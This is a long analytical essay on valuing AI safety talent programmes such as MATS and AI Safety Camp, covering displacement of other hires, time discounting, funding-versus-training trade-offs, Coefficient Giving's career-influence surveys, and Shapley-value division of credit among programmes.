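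Another commenter disagreed, partly on the grounds that very little of the good that people in AI safety do comes from their research, and that they help others understand the risks and what might reduce them. This commenter doubted the argument even for research, since the field attracts very able people who already use AI models to improve their own work, and nobody needs five years of experience to be useful. The first commenter accepted that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but said that newcomers who can't contribute to research are less useful to mentors and collaborators, so they get fewer chances to learn. The first commenter added that if people managing AI agents lack some minimum knowledge of AI safety, another AI agent might soon be able to do their job.

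In reply to a separate question about timelines, Asya Bergal said she thought short timelines weakened the case for work with high school students. But she had often seen people in other groups, including some university students, become useful within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building still looked very good to her even on very short timelines. Someone else added that high school students sometimes become useful in less than a year too.

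The careers Bergal collected include some very fast starts. Max Nadeau, who now works on technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, met a Redwood researcher at a retreat and was offered a job as a teaching assistant at its machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. This led to an internship. Neel Nanda spent about a year on internships before joining Anthropic, and describes the first one as "kind of useless impact wise". But Marius Hobbhahn, who was given a book on superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015, didn't begin safety research until 2022, after years of preparatory study. Since Bergal selected these people herself, we can't infer from their careers how long a typical newcomer takes.

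If useful research ends in two years and a convert needs one year to get started, a conversion is worth 0.8 discounted years. If half of all converts never become useful, the average falls to 0.4. Bringing a capable researcher forward by six months is worth 0.53, so on the first commenter's assumptions, one such acceleration is worth more than one conversion.

But few people should be that sure of the end date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He lists training promising students among the projects that are usually less valuable than quicker ones over three years but can be very valuable over longer periods.

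A funder can deal with this by averaging over several end dates. Suppose useful research is equally likely to last 3, 10 or 30 more years. A student who starts in three years is worth 0, 2.0 or 2.6 discounted years, an average of about 1.5. Using only the middle date would give 2.0, which is too high because it ignores the chance that the student arrives too late. Even so, 1.5 is nearly three times the value of a half-year acceleration today.

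## Whether someone else would have filled the role

Displacement, the *D* in the general formula, is the research that other people would have done but don't because the participant came. To measure it, an evaluator would have to follow a chain of hires. Suppose Ines, the physics graduate who joined a team studying neural networks, beat one runner-up. The runner-up then took a job at another organisation, and the person who would have had that job went back to software engineering. The field gained Ines and lost the engineer, so its net gain is the difference in value between their research. If the other organisation would have left its job empty without the runner-up, nobody would have dropped out, and the field would have gained a whole researcher.

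The share of a participant's research that displacement cancels is therefore roughly

displaced share = chance that someone else would have filled the post × chance that the chain ends with someone leaving the field × value of that person's research relative to the participant's

With invented values of 80%, 70% and 90%, the displaced share is 50%. If the chance of the post going to someone else were 20% instead of 80%, the share would fall to 13%. Even if an equally good candidate would have taken the post six months later, filling it now still adds half a researcher-year to the field.

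### Jobs, grants and mentors

Jobs, grants and mentors' time can each run short, and a newcomer displaces people only when she uses up something scarce.

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that some of the larger organisations had internal headcount limits that stopped them from growing even when they had the capacity. In a team like that, hiring one candidate means rejecting another. A researcher who lives on a grant doesn't take anyone's job, but if the funder has more good proposals than money, her grant displaces someone else's.

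The interviews suggest that supervision is a major limit on hiring at technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with money to hire more people wait for candidates who need little help.

If a field has 100 research leads who can each supervise three juniors, it has room for 300 juniors. Once those places are full, another junior adds nothing, but a new lead adds four researchers, herself and three juniors who were waiting for a supervisor. A fellowship that produced 50 juniors and two leads would add eight researchers to this field, all because of the leads.

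In practice the limit is less rigid. In the comments on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Linda Linsefors explained that AI Safety Camp sets a much lower bar for its research leads than MATS does for its mentors, so it has many more of them, and some learn to lead during the camp. Kidd wrote there that a shortage of people who can scope and lead projects largely limits how many researchers the field can support. He also said that several MATS mentors, including Neel Nanda, credit MATS with helping them develop as research leads, and that several MATS alumni say the same of the camp. A programme that trains leads reduces displacement for other programmes' graduates.

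Founders can create new jobs instead of filling existing ones. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Marius Hobbhahn says that MATS gave him time to develop the agenda for Apollo Research, run experiments and find his first colleagues. He had concluded that nobody was building evaluations for deceptive AI, so he didn't displace anyone. But Apollo's starting capital came from AI safety philanthropists who might have funded something else, and some of its staff might have done safety research elsewhere.

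### Who is scarce in 2026

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) summarizes about three years of posts on hiring and is the source of the estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year. Żurek finds that the field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones, and that research managers are especially hard to find.

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) reports that the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year, while applications from would-be MATS mentors grow by 50% and applications from would-be fellows grow faster still. If the field has about 1,400 people, as one forum commenter extrapolated, 25% growth means 350 new positions a year, or one for every six or seven fellowship graduates. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought 1,400 was too low, but even twice as many people would mean only one new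 position for about every three graduates.

This is a crude estimate, because some people do several fellowships, others return to a PhD, and researchers who leave the field free up posts. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 80% placement rate that MATS reports. If that rate held for every fellowship, the field would have to absorb 1,600 to 2,000 graduates from this year alone. Żurek thinks the true rate may be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. Still, a funder who assumes that displacement cancels only half of a junior researcher's contribution may well be too optimistic.

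Displacement may also get worse for juniors. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research said senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than juniors do, because juniors often accept bad code without noticing. They expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

Some evidence suggests less displacement. Żurek reports that many fellowships leave places unfilled, even though many accept under 3% of applicants, so a fellow may be taking a place that would have stayed empty. A critic of Kidd's essay replied that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and similar organisations can absorb a lot of talent, although the critic thought this would often be bad for the world.

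Generalists, the people who run programmes, manage staff and organise projects, seem much harder to replace. Żurek counts at least three posts from mid-April 2026 alone about how hard they are to hire. According to one, which announced a new residency for generalists, research openings attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five at most are qualified. It also gave an estimate of about 300 graduates this year from programmes for people outside research. Its writers were recruiting for such a programme, but Żurek had also heard of generalist openings with hundreds of applicants and almost nobody suitable.

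A capable generalist therefore displaces few people and may make a lot of research possible. In Żurek's example, a good head of operations lets an organisation hire several more researchers.

Grantmakers are the most disputed case. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) puts their number at 30 to 60 worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog, says that when a strong candidate declines an offer, there is often one fewer grantmaker as a result. A new hire would probably direct more than $30M in the first year, and without that person the money is usually delayed by another year. If so, displacement in these posts is close to zero.

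Readers found this hard to reconcile with the number of applicants. The hiring round drew over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. When someone asked why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser answered that it only hires people who meet a high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets temporary grantmakers to move millions of dollars within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that the new staff would spend much of their time planning and finding founders, which takes far longer per dollar. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, said he had not seen evidence that this more active kind of grantmaking works well enough to justify the hiring.

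So these posts stay empty partly because the employer has chosen a high standard. A training programme can fill them only by producing people who meet that standard.

Much of this evidence also comes from a few people. Żurek had been around the field for four months when she published her review, and she warns that it relies heavily on MATS, Kidd and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Kidd names founders and training programmes as the main constraints, and acknowledges that he has a conflict of interest because he runs one of those programmes. Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

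### Asking employers

A programme's own records can't show what an employer would have done without its graduate. Several tests from the discussion of the 17-programme audit use employers' records instead, including how long vacancies last, how often employers re-advertise them, and how many people apply for each hire. Another option is to ask the manager, when the hire is made, who the other finalists were and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

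How long a post stays vacant can mislead on its own. Coefficient Giving's posts can stay empty despite many applications, while a junior research post might fill within a week and still go to someone far better than the runner-up. Asking the hiring manager what they would have done without the candidate deals with both cases. Managers who have just hired someone like to think that the choice mattered, so it would help to have them write down their fallback before the candidate accepts.

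Declined offers would be even better evidence, because they show what the employer does without that candidate. Muehlhauser's remark about grantmakers is an informal version of this test. If research teams kept records of declined offers, they could report how often they then offered the job to the runner-up, reopened the search or gave up. An evaluator would still need to find out where the runner-up went, which is often visible on a public profile.

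80,000 Hours says that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the organisation hired a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering. The figure doesn't separate organisations that would otherwise have hired someone else from those that would have hired nobody.

### Paying a researcher or training a new one

Even if a newcomer displaces nobody, the funder could have spent the money on someone already trained. Holton and Yagudin describe the choice as paying about $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work or about $40,000 to create a new researcher. The $80,000 is their rough estimate from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. They don't explain the $40,000, which is above their headline range for AI Safety Camp.

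At those prices the new researcher looks like a bargain, but someone has to pay her salary afterwards. If a government or a company does, the original funder gets her later research for "free", as Holton and Yagudin put it. But that research may not add to the field, because the company might otherwise have hired someone else for the same job.

If the original funder pays her $80,000 a year, her first year costs $120,000 in total, and after that she costs the same as anyone else. A funder with a fixed budget then gains only the difference in value between her project and the one it replaces. A commenter called Rocket pointed out that the replaced project is the least valuable one the funder would otherwise have funded. Suppose a funder can afford six projects, which it values at 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and a new researcher proposes one worth 9.5. The funder drops the project worth 5 and gains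 4.5. Comparing the new project with the next best one, worth 9, would give a gain of only 0.5. Holton agreed that the comparison should be with the project at the funding bar. If the funder has money left over, it drops nothing and gains the full 9.5.

Kidd called the choice between the $80,000 and the $40,000 a false equivalence, since a funder can't pay good researchers whom nobody has trained. He believes that a lack of training and mentorship limits the supply of researchers more than a lack of money does. He would expect substantially less impact if all of MATS's money went to grants for independent researchers instead, and he noted that many people with such grants had themselves enrolled in MATS. Linsefors agreed about redirecting MATS's money but was less sure that mentorship was the tightest limit. Holton accepted that programmes at different career stages complement one another.

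If training and salaries are complements, a funder should spend more on whichever is holding the other back. In 2024, Holton and Yagudin could not tell whether the field was shorter of researchers or of money, because either shortage could explain why so many questions were unstudied. Holton guessed that adding new researchers was worth more than giving established ones more money, partly because newcomers attract funding from companies and governments. Funding seems to have become less of a limit since then, as Coefficient Giving has unspent money. But there is a surplus of junior researchers, so another fellowship for them would probably do little to get that money spent.

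### A $4M fellowship

Suppose a funder pays $4M for a fellowship with 60 places, and 42 of the fellows later do safety research. Without the fellowship, nine of those 42 would never have entered the field, and the other 33 would have entered half a year later. Everyone starts one year from now and stops ten years after that. Research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, and displacement cancels half the gain. All fellows are of standard quality.

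| Step | Calculation | Years of research |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the grant with all 42 careers | 42 × 10 | 420 |
| Leave out research the fellows would have done anyway | 9 × 10 + 33 × 0.5 | 106.5 |
| Discount later research by 20% a year | 9 × 3.57 + 33 × 0.42 | 46 |
| Subtract research that others would have done | 46 ÷ 2 | 23 |

The naive count gives 105 years per $1M, and the full calculation gives a little under six. Spending the money directly on researchers who would otherwise have left the field would buy 5 years of immediate research per $1M at $200,000 a year, or 12.5 years at $80,000. The fellowship therefore adds slightly more research per dollar than funding the more expensive researchers, but would add less if displacement rose above 57%. It adds less than funding the cheaper researchers even with no displacement. The comparison favours the fellowship because it leaves out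 the salaries that somebody will have to pay its graduates.

The next table changes one input at a time, using invented but plausible ranges.

| Input | Main case | Unfavourable case | Result | Favourable case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share displaced | 50% | 90% | 5 | 10% | 41 |
| Fellows converted, out of the 42 | 9 | 3 | 14 | 18 | 37 |
| Loss of value per year of delay | 20% | 30% | 16 | 10% | 34 |
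| Time until fellows start | 1 year | 3 years | 15 | None | 29 |
| Time gained by the other fellows | 6 months | None | 16 | 1 year | 29 |
| Length of career | 10 years | 5 years | 19 | 20 years | 25 |

Displacement changes the result most, by a factor of nine between its two cases. The range is wide because no programme in the audit has published anything on displacement. Even a narrower range of 25% to 75% would change the result threefold, slightly more than the range for conversions does. Career length matters least, because the discount already removes most of the value of the later years.

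Using one displacement rate for all 42 researchers hides the biggest differences between them. Suppose one fellow also founds an organisation that employs ten researchers for ten years, starting two years from now. If none of the ten would otherwise have done safety research, and the money would not have paid for other research, the organisation adds about 29 discounted years, more than the rest of the grant. If eight of them would have done equally good safety research elsewhere, without displacing anyone, it adds about six. To do the same calculation for Apollo, we would need to know where its staff and starting capital would have gone without it, which Hobbhahn's account of its origins doesn't cover.

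## Surveys that ask researchers what influenced their careers

The estimates so far start with a programme and follow its participants forward. A funder can also work backwards, by asking people who already do valuable work what brought them to it. The answers let the funder compare fellowships with other influences, such as a book or a friend, which may have mattered more. The main drawback is that these surveys include only people who made it into the field.

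Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran two surveys of this kind, in 2020 and 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* relies on them for its claim that programmes can reliably change what people do with their careers.

### The 2020 sample

The first survey, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), covered more than AI safety. Rose sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. The groups included technical AI work, AI policy and building the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Another large group had unclear plans. The respondents shared an interest in longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-run future.

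The survey was invitation-only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and had started to look that way since mid-2017. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to forgo a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that respondents would later rate.

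Of 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each received $200 for answering questions that probably took about three hours. Because 90% responded, non-response matters far less here than in the alumni surveys by MATS and AI Safety Camp. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger source of uncertainty, because someone doing good work had no chance of an invitation if none of the advisers knew them.

The sample was also less recent than the team intended. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they reported date from 2015 to 2018.

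### Four ways to count an influence

Respondents first brainstormed everything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. They picked the four most important factors and only then saw a list of 34 organisations, writings, groups and forums. They rated how much each had helped or hindered them and named the three that had helped most. The team derived four measures from these answers.

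| Measure | Did respondents see a list? | What the team counted |
|---|---|---|
| Top four factors | No | Share of all 867 answers that named the influence |
| Any mention | No | Share of respondents who brought it up while brainstorming |
| Impact points | Yes | A score for each rating, from −10 to 10 |
| Top three influences | Yes | Share of answers that named the influence |

Each of a person's four factors counted equally, even if one had mattered far more than the rest, and respondents did not have to divide a fixed amount of credit among them. If one answer named two influences, staff split it between them, so a careers call with 80,000 Hours usually counted half for the organisation and half for the adviser.

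Impact points reflect how much something helped a respondent, but only roughly. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" earned three and "helped a lot" earned ten, and respondents could use the top rating up to three times. A newsletter that slightly helped 100 people therefore scores the same as a bootcamp that helped ten people a lot. A funder who thinks one decisive influence is worth 100 slight ones would rate the bootcamp ten times as high as the newsletter.

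None of the four measures estimates what people would have done otherwise. The brainstorming instructions told respondents not to worry about whether something else would have had the same effect. Later questions covered that, but the measures don't use the answers.

Showing respondents a list changed the results a lot. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the measures that used the list, and 13th or 15th on those that didn't. Local effective altruism groups came first or joint first without the list, and fourth or seventh with it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, text or group among their top four factors, then ranking a different one above it once they saw the list.

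The team recommends giving the four measures about equal weight. That is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but a funder judging its own grants should trust the unprompted answers more. When a funder's questionnaire names an organisation and the funder knows who is answering, people may report whether they like the organisation rather than whether it influenced them.

### Weighting the respondents

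Advisers also gave each respondent a weight for the expected altruistic value of their career, so that two people with a weight of 50 count as much as one with a weight of 100. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. The team published its results both with and without the weights.

A few respondents with large weights can dominate the results. If nine respondents each have a weight of 20 and a tenth has a weight of 420, an influence that only the tenth names gets 10% of the unweighted credit and 70% of the weighted credit. In the real survey, weighting made a moderate difference overall but a large one for OpenAI, whose employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. An organization can therefore score well by employing people who were already in the field.

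The team and its advisers spent a fair amount of time on the weights but stress how uncertain these are. One adviser assigned a weight to each of the 217 respondents, including some they didn't know. Other advisers gave their own weights where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they'd had more time to do something impressive, so the weighted results lean towards older influences. Open Philanthropy keeps the individual weights private, so outsiders can't test different ones.

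### What the first survey found

Across the 34 listed influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. Rose reports that on one unprompted measure, which also allowed a comparison with individuals, direct contact with specific people received about 30% of the credit and organisations 40%. Some people who gave advice or made introductions scored as high as whole organisations.

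Before the survey, the team thought a few efforts might have had over 100 times as much impact on respondents as the rest. The highest-scoring efforts received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring ones, and none received more than 10% of the total. The survey's design may partly explain why the points weren't more concentrated, since the team listed influences it already expected to matter and each rating was worth at most ten points.

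These totals also don't account for cost. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* estimates that, per dollar, the best tenth of the team's grantmaking has at least ten times the impact of the worst tenth. Two influences with equal scores could easily differ that much in impact per dollar.

The results on groups show how hard it is to infer cause from the credit respondents give. University groups received 64% of the impact points for all groups, or 76% with weights. Rose found that groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44%, or 53% with weights. Starting groups at similar universities might achieve less than these figures suggest, because those four had existed for much longer than many others, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. A student keen enough to start a group might well have entered the field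 without one, although some said that running the group drew them in.

### The 2023 survey

The second survey had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. It again asked them to name their four most important influences without showing them a list. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

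| Influence | Respondents who put it in their top four | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx, effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
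| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

Bergal concedes that the sample was ad hoc and came partly through organisations that also do capacity-building. This could greatly inflate the 60% figure, because people a programme puts forward have usually had some contact with it. She also says respondents may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind because Open Philanthropy was asking. Her team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but the published figures are uncorrected.

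The 60% also partly reflects how much of the field the team funds. It supports 80,000 Hours, university groups and the organisation behind the EA Global conferences, so someone who entered the field through almost any organised route would have encountered one of its grantees. Even so, about 130 people named no grantee. Some of those who did name one would surely have entered the field anyway, since naming a programme among four influences is a much weaker claim than saying it was necessary.

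The survey is evidence against the view that careers in this field are too random for programmes to matter. If they were, people asked an open question about their lives would mostly mention parents, partners and luck. But tractability depends on how often attempts to influence someone succeed, and the survey can't show this because it recorded only successes. The 82 people who credited a university group might have come from 500 students or from 20,000.

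### Why MATS scored 2%

MATS received six mentions in the survey, as many as the Atlas Fellowship and far fewer than 80,000 Hours. This is very weak evidence of what a grant to MATS would achieve now, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was starting up. Ryan Kidd took part in its pilot and has co-led it only since late 2022. Many of the 446 fellows that MATS now counts came too late to be in the survey.

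Any programme's alumni also take time to appear in such data. In the 2020 survey, two to four years often passed between someone first hearing of effective altruism and becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. The delay should be shorter for MATS fellows, who have usually heard of AI safety long before they apply, but they still need time to become known.

The comparison with university groups is also uneven, because that row combines many groups. The 2020 survey alone found 66 distinct groups of all kinds. Suppose 60 MATS alumni and 820 former members of university groups were working in the field in 2023. If the survey reached them all, six mentions of MATS and 82 of university groups would be the same success rate of 10%.

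Asking researchers for their most important influences also favours whatever first made them care about AI safety over whatever later made them good at it. For example, when Bergal asked Kidd, the director of MATS, what had mattered most, he ranked seven influences, starting with his university's effective altruism group and Ord's book *The Precipice*. The MATS reading group came fifth and its research phase seventh. A survey that counted only each person's top four influences would not have credited MATS, although Kidd says the programme started his career.

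The bottom of the table is too noisy to rank. One more mention would have put MATS level with Redwood's bootcamps. Rose argues that even five mentions are worth knowing about when each respondent's career may be very valuable. By that standard, MATS's six mentions look encouraging for such a young programme.

### From answers to researchers per dollar

To estimate value for money from survey answers, a funder has to scale the answers up to the whole field, estimate and subtract the number of people who would have entered anyway, and divide by cost. Suppose 600 people entered AI safety over three years, and 60 of the 300 surveyed (20%) say a careers service influenced them. The service spent $6M in the years when it influenced them. On average, the 60 say they would have been 80% likely to enter without it.

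| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up to everyone who entered | 600 × 20% | 120 people |
| Keep those who would not have entered otherwise | 120 × 20% | 24 people |
| Divide by cost | 24 ÷ $6M | 4 per $1M |

Ten years of research starting now is worth 4.5 years after discounting. At that value for each researcher, this comes to 18 researcher-years per $1M before displacement. If the 60 had put their chances at 90% instead of 80%, the result would be nine. A count of mentions supports only the first step, which would give 90 on its own.

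The estimate also depends on how respondents are found. Suppose the survey reached half of the 300 through training programmes, and 32% of that half named the service, compared with 8% of the other half. If people with ties to those programmes make up only a fifth of the field, the true share is 0.2 × 32% + 0.8 × 8%, or 12.8%, and the service produced about 2.6 researchers per $1M instead of four. Coefficient Giving could make this correction if it recorded how it found each respondent. Drawing the sample from staff pages and author lists, rather than through grantees, would be better.

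Neither published survey includes costs or estimates of how likely respondents would have been to enter the field without each influence. Their counts of mentions also combine participants with staff. A person can credit a fellowship because teaching there led to a job, which a funder would value differently from training a new researcher.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey, warns that its questions on what had helped or put off respondents can't necessarily be used to compare the total impact of different factors. The same applies to counts of top-four mentions, because a summer that changed someone's life counts the same as another person's fourth most important influence.

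### The people who did not enter

Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey mostly collected success stories. It has little information on people who began moving towards longtermist work and then turned away, or who might have started if someone had approached them differently. An influence that attracted 10 people and repelled 20 equally good ones would therefore look like a success in the survey.

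The survey covered only people who liked effective altruism or related ideas enough to build careers on them. They had first heard of these ideas at 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been best. The team took this as some evidence for outreach in schools, but the survey missed anyone who heard about AI risk at 16, found it off-putting and never came back. Memory may also distort the results, since committed adults can easily overestimate how receptive they were as teenagers.

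Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study a rare disease by starting with patients. In a case-control study, they also recruit similar people without the disease and ask both groups about past exposures. A funder could likewise ask AI safety researchers and equally qualified people in other jobs which programmes they had attended. It would have to ask about attendance rather than what influenced them, because people outside the field can't say what brought them into it.

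Suppose 300 researchers and 300 comparable software engineers and academics answer, and 25% of the researchers had belonged to a university group, against 10% of the others. The odds of membership are 0.25 ÷ 0.75 among researchers and 0.10 ÷ 0.90 among the others, which makes them three times as high among researchers. If membership caused the whole difference, and few people from this pool enter AI safety, then the share of the member-researchers who would not have entered without a group is

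1 − 1 ÷ 3 = 67%

or 50 of the 75. If 25% of the comparison group had also been members, the estimate would be zero, however warmly the 75 spoke of their groups.

The 67% estimate would have a sampling error of roughly 10 to 20 points either way, much smaller than that of a near-miss study of a few hundred people. But students who join an AI safety group were already more interested in AI safety than their classmates, so some of the threefold difference would exist even if the groups had no effect. A near-miss study mostly avoids this problem, while a case-control study needs good information on how interested people were beforehand.

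### The 2026 testimonials

Bergal could not share the written survey answers, so she asked nine people how they had come to do their current work and what had mattered most. Unlike a table of mentions, their accounts show the order of events and sometimes what the person might have done instead.

Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try AI safety without committing his life to it. The call also put him in touch with people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but had not thought to contact. This is better evidence of a conversion than a top-four mention, because he had a specific alternative and nearly took it. But it doesn't show that the call was necessary, since he also credits a summer camp, friends at Cambridge and a year of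 internships.

Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, was given *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard, and he joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He then attended a long workshop and a Redwood bootcamp, did an internship and ran the Harvard group for a time. He says students there kept prompting him to apply for things. A survey would count four of these steps as separate influences, but if he is right, several might never have happened without the dining-hall group.

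Hobbhahn's account shows how money can matter apart from training. Personal grants removed his worry that safety research was financially irresponsible, and encouraged him because someone had thought him worth the risk. Kidd even lists a failed application to the research group CLR among his influences, because it introduced him to ideas he later used at MATS.

These stories can show how a programme might change a career, but not how often it does. Bergal chose the people herself, looking for those who had started within the last five years and were already doing visibly useful work. An AI model, Claude, wrote most of the summaries. Three of the nine people came through Harvard, two now work for Coefficient Giving, and one runs an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds.

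Four of the nine also credit one of two small workshop series from 2022, Impact Generator and Icecone, neither of which has its own row in the published results of the 2023 survey. Small, intensive events may influence careers more than such a survey can detect, staff may have counted them under another heading, or the nine may come from one social circle. Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, left Icecone convinced that he should do something about AI risk. He called the resources spent on each attendee "kind of absurd" and took them as a sign that his involvement mattered. To value that workshop, a funder would need to know how much it cost and what everyone else who attended went on to do.

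## Dividing credit among several influences

In a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, a researcher at Apollo Research wrote that the camp's sixth edition got them into the field, and that no other formal programme they knew of could have replaced it. The project they began there also received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Several of their colleagues at Apollo are camp alumni too, and Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence.

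The camp, the fund and MATS could each be right to claim that this person would not be doing this job without them. A funder who adds up their claims will count one researcher three times.

### Counting over every order

A programme's but-for impact is the difference between the outcome with the programme and the outcome without it, with everything else unchanged. Suppose Ines, the physics graduate, needed an introductory course, a fellowship and a research grant, and would have given up if any of them had been missing. Each then has a but-for impact of one researcher, so the three impacts sum to three researchers.

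The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit into shares that always add up to the actual total. Each contributor's share is the average value they add across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Three contributors can join in six orders, and in this case the last to join always adds the researcher, because all three are needed.

| Order of joining | Course adds | Fellowship adds | Grant adds |
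|---|---|---|---|
| Course, fellowship, grant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Course, grant, fellowship | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fellowship, course, grant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fellowship, grant, course | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant, course, fellowship | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grant, fellowship, course | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Ines really took the course first, but the calculation ignores that. Otherwise the grantmaker could claim the whole researcher just by arriving last.

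But-for impacts can also sum to too little. Suppose Ines attended two fellowships, and either one alone would have brought her into the field. Removing just one would have changed nothing, so each has a but-for impact of zero. Each has a Shapley value of a half, because it comes first in one of the two possible orders, and whichever fellowship comes first adds the researcher.

Most real cases lie between these two, because programmes change people's chances. Suppose Ines's chance of becoming a researcher depends on what she is offered:

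| Offered | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Grant only | 10% |
| Course only | 20% |
| Course and grant | 30% |
| Fellowship only | 40% |
| Course and fellowship | 60% |
| Fellowship and grant | 60% |
| All three | 90% |

If the course comes first, then the fellowship, then the grant, the course raises her chance from 10% to 20%, the fellowship raises it to 60% and the grant raises it to 90%. They add 10, 40 and 30 percentage points respectively. Averaging each one's contribution across all six possible orders gives the last column below.

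| Programme | But-for impact | Points added in the six orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 30 | 10, 10, 20, 30, 20, 30 | 20 |
| Fellowship | 60 | 40, 60, 30, 30, 60, 50 | 45 |
| Grant | 30 | 30, 10, 30, 20, 0, 0 | 15 |
| Sum | 120 | | 80 |

Together the programmes raised her chance by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. The Shapley values add up to those 80 points and exclude the 10% chance she had anyway. The but-for impacts add up to 120 points, 50% more than the real effect.

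For *n* contributors the general formula is

Shapley value of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out contributor *i*, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v* is what a group achieves. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

### The argument for Shapley values

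Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who work together should maximise their Shapley values instead of their but-for impact. He borrows an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each has a but-for impact of 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so both choose the joint project and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones, so maximising those would lead them to choose the separate projects.

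Sempere also likes the rule because it is the only one that meets four simple requirements. The values must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal values, the order in which people act must not matter, and someone who never adds anything must get nothing. The last requirement does not follow from the other three, although Sempere suggests it might. An equal split among everyone present satisfies the first three but still gives credit to a person who added nothing.

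In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one post, and several equally qualified people who would otherwise be idle apply for it. Each applicant has a but-for impact of zero, since another would have taken the post. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75% of the work's value and each applicant's is 8.3%. With *n* applicants, the organisation gets *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), because it adds the full value in every order except those in which it comes first. With seven applicants, it therefore gets 87.5% (Sempere gives 85.7%, which is the figure for six). In a field with many junior applicants per post, a fellowship that trained one of them would share that applicant's very small portion of the credit, and most of the credit would go to whoever created the post.

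### Deciding about one grant

The anonymous essay *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends but-for impact. In its example, Victoria hears of effective altruism through Giving What We Can and donates $1m to charities that another group, ACE, recommends. If all three were necessary for the donation, each had a but-for impact of $1m. The essay accepts this but argues that we can't add the three figures together. Their joint impact is also $1m, measured by comparison with a world without any of them.

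This removes the paradox, but a funder with several grantees could still overpay. Suppose a course, a fellowship and a grant each cost $60,000 per person, all three are needed to produce one more researcher, and the funder would pay at most $100,000 for that researcher. Considered separately, each seems to buy $100,000 of value for $60,000, so the funder approves all three and pays $180,000 for one researcher. The funder could have caught the mistake by comparing each $60,000 cost with a Shapley share of about $33,000, or by comparing funding all three with funding none.

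Suppose other people have already paid for the course and the fellowship, and will not take their money back. Whether there is a researcher now depends on the remaining $60,000. A funder who compared that cost with a Shapley share of $33,000 would refuse and lose a researcher valued at $100,000. This funder needs to know what will happen without its grant, given what everyone else will do.

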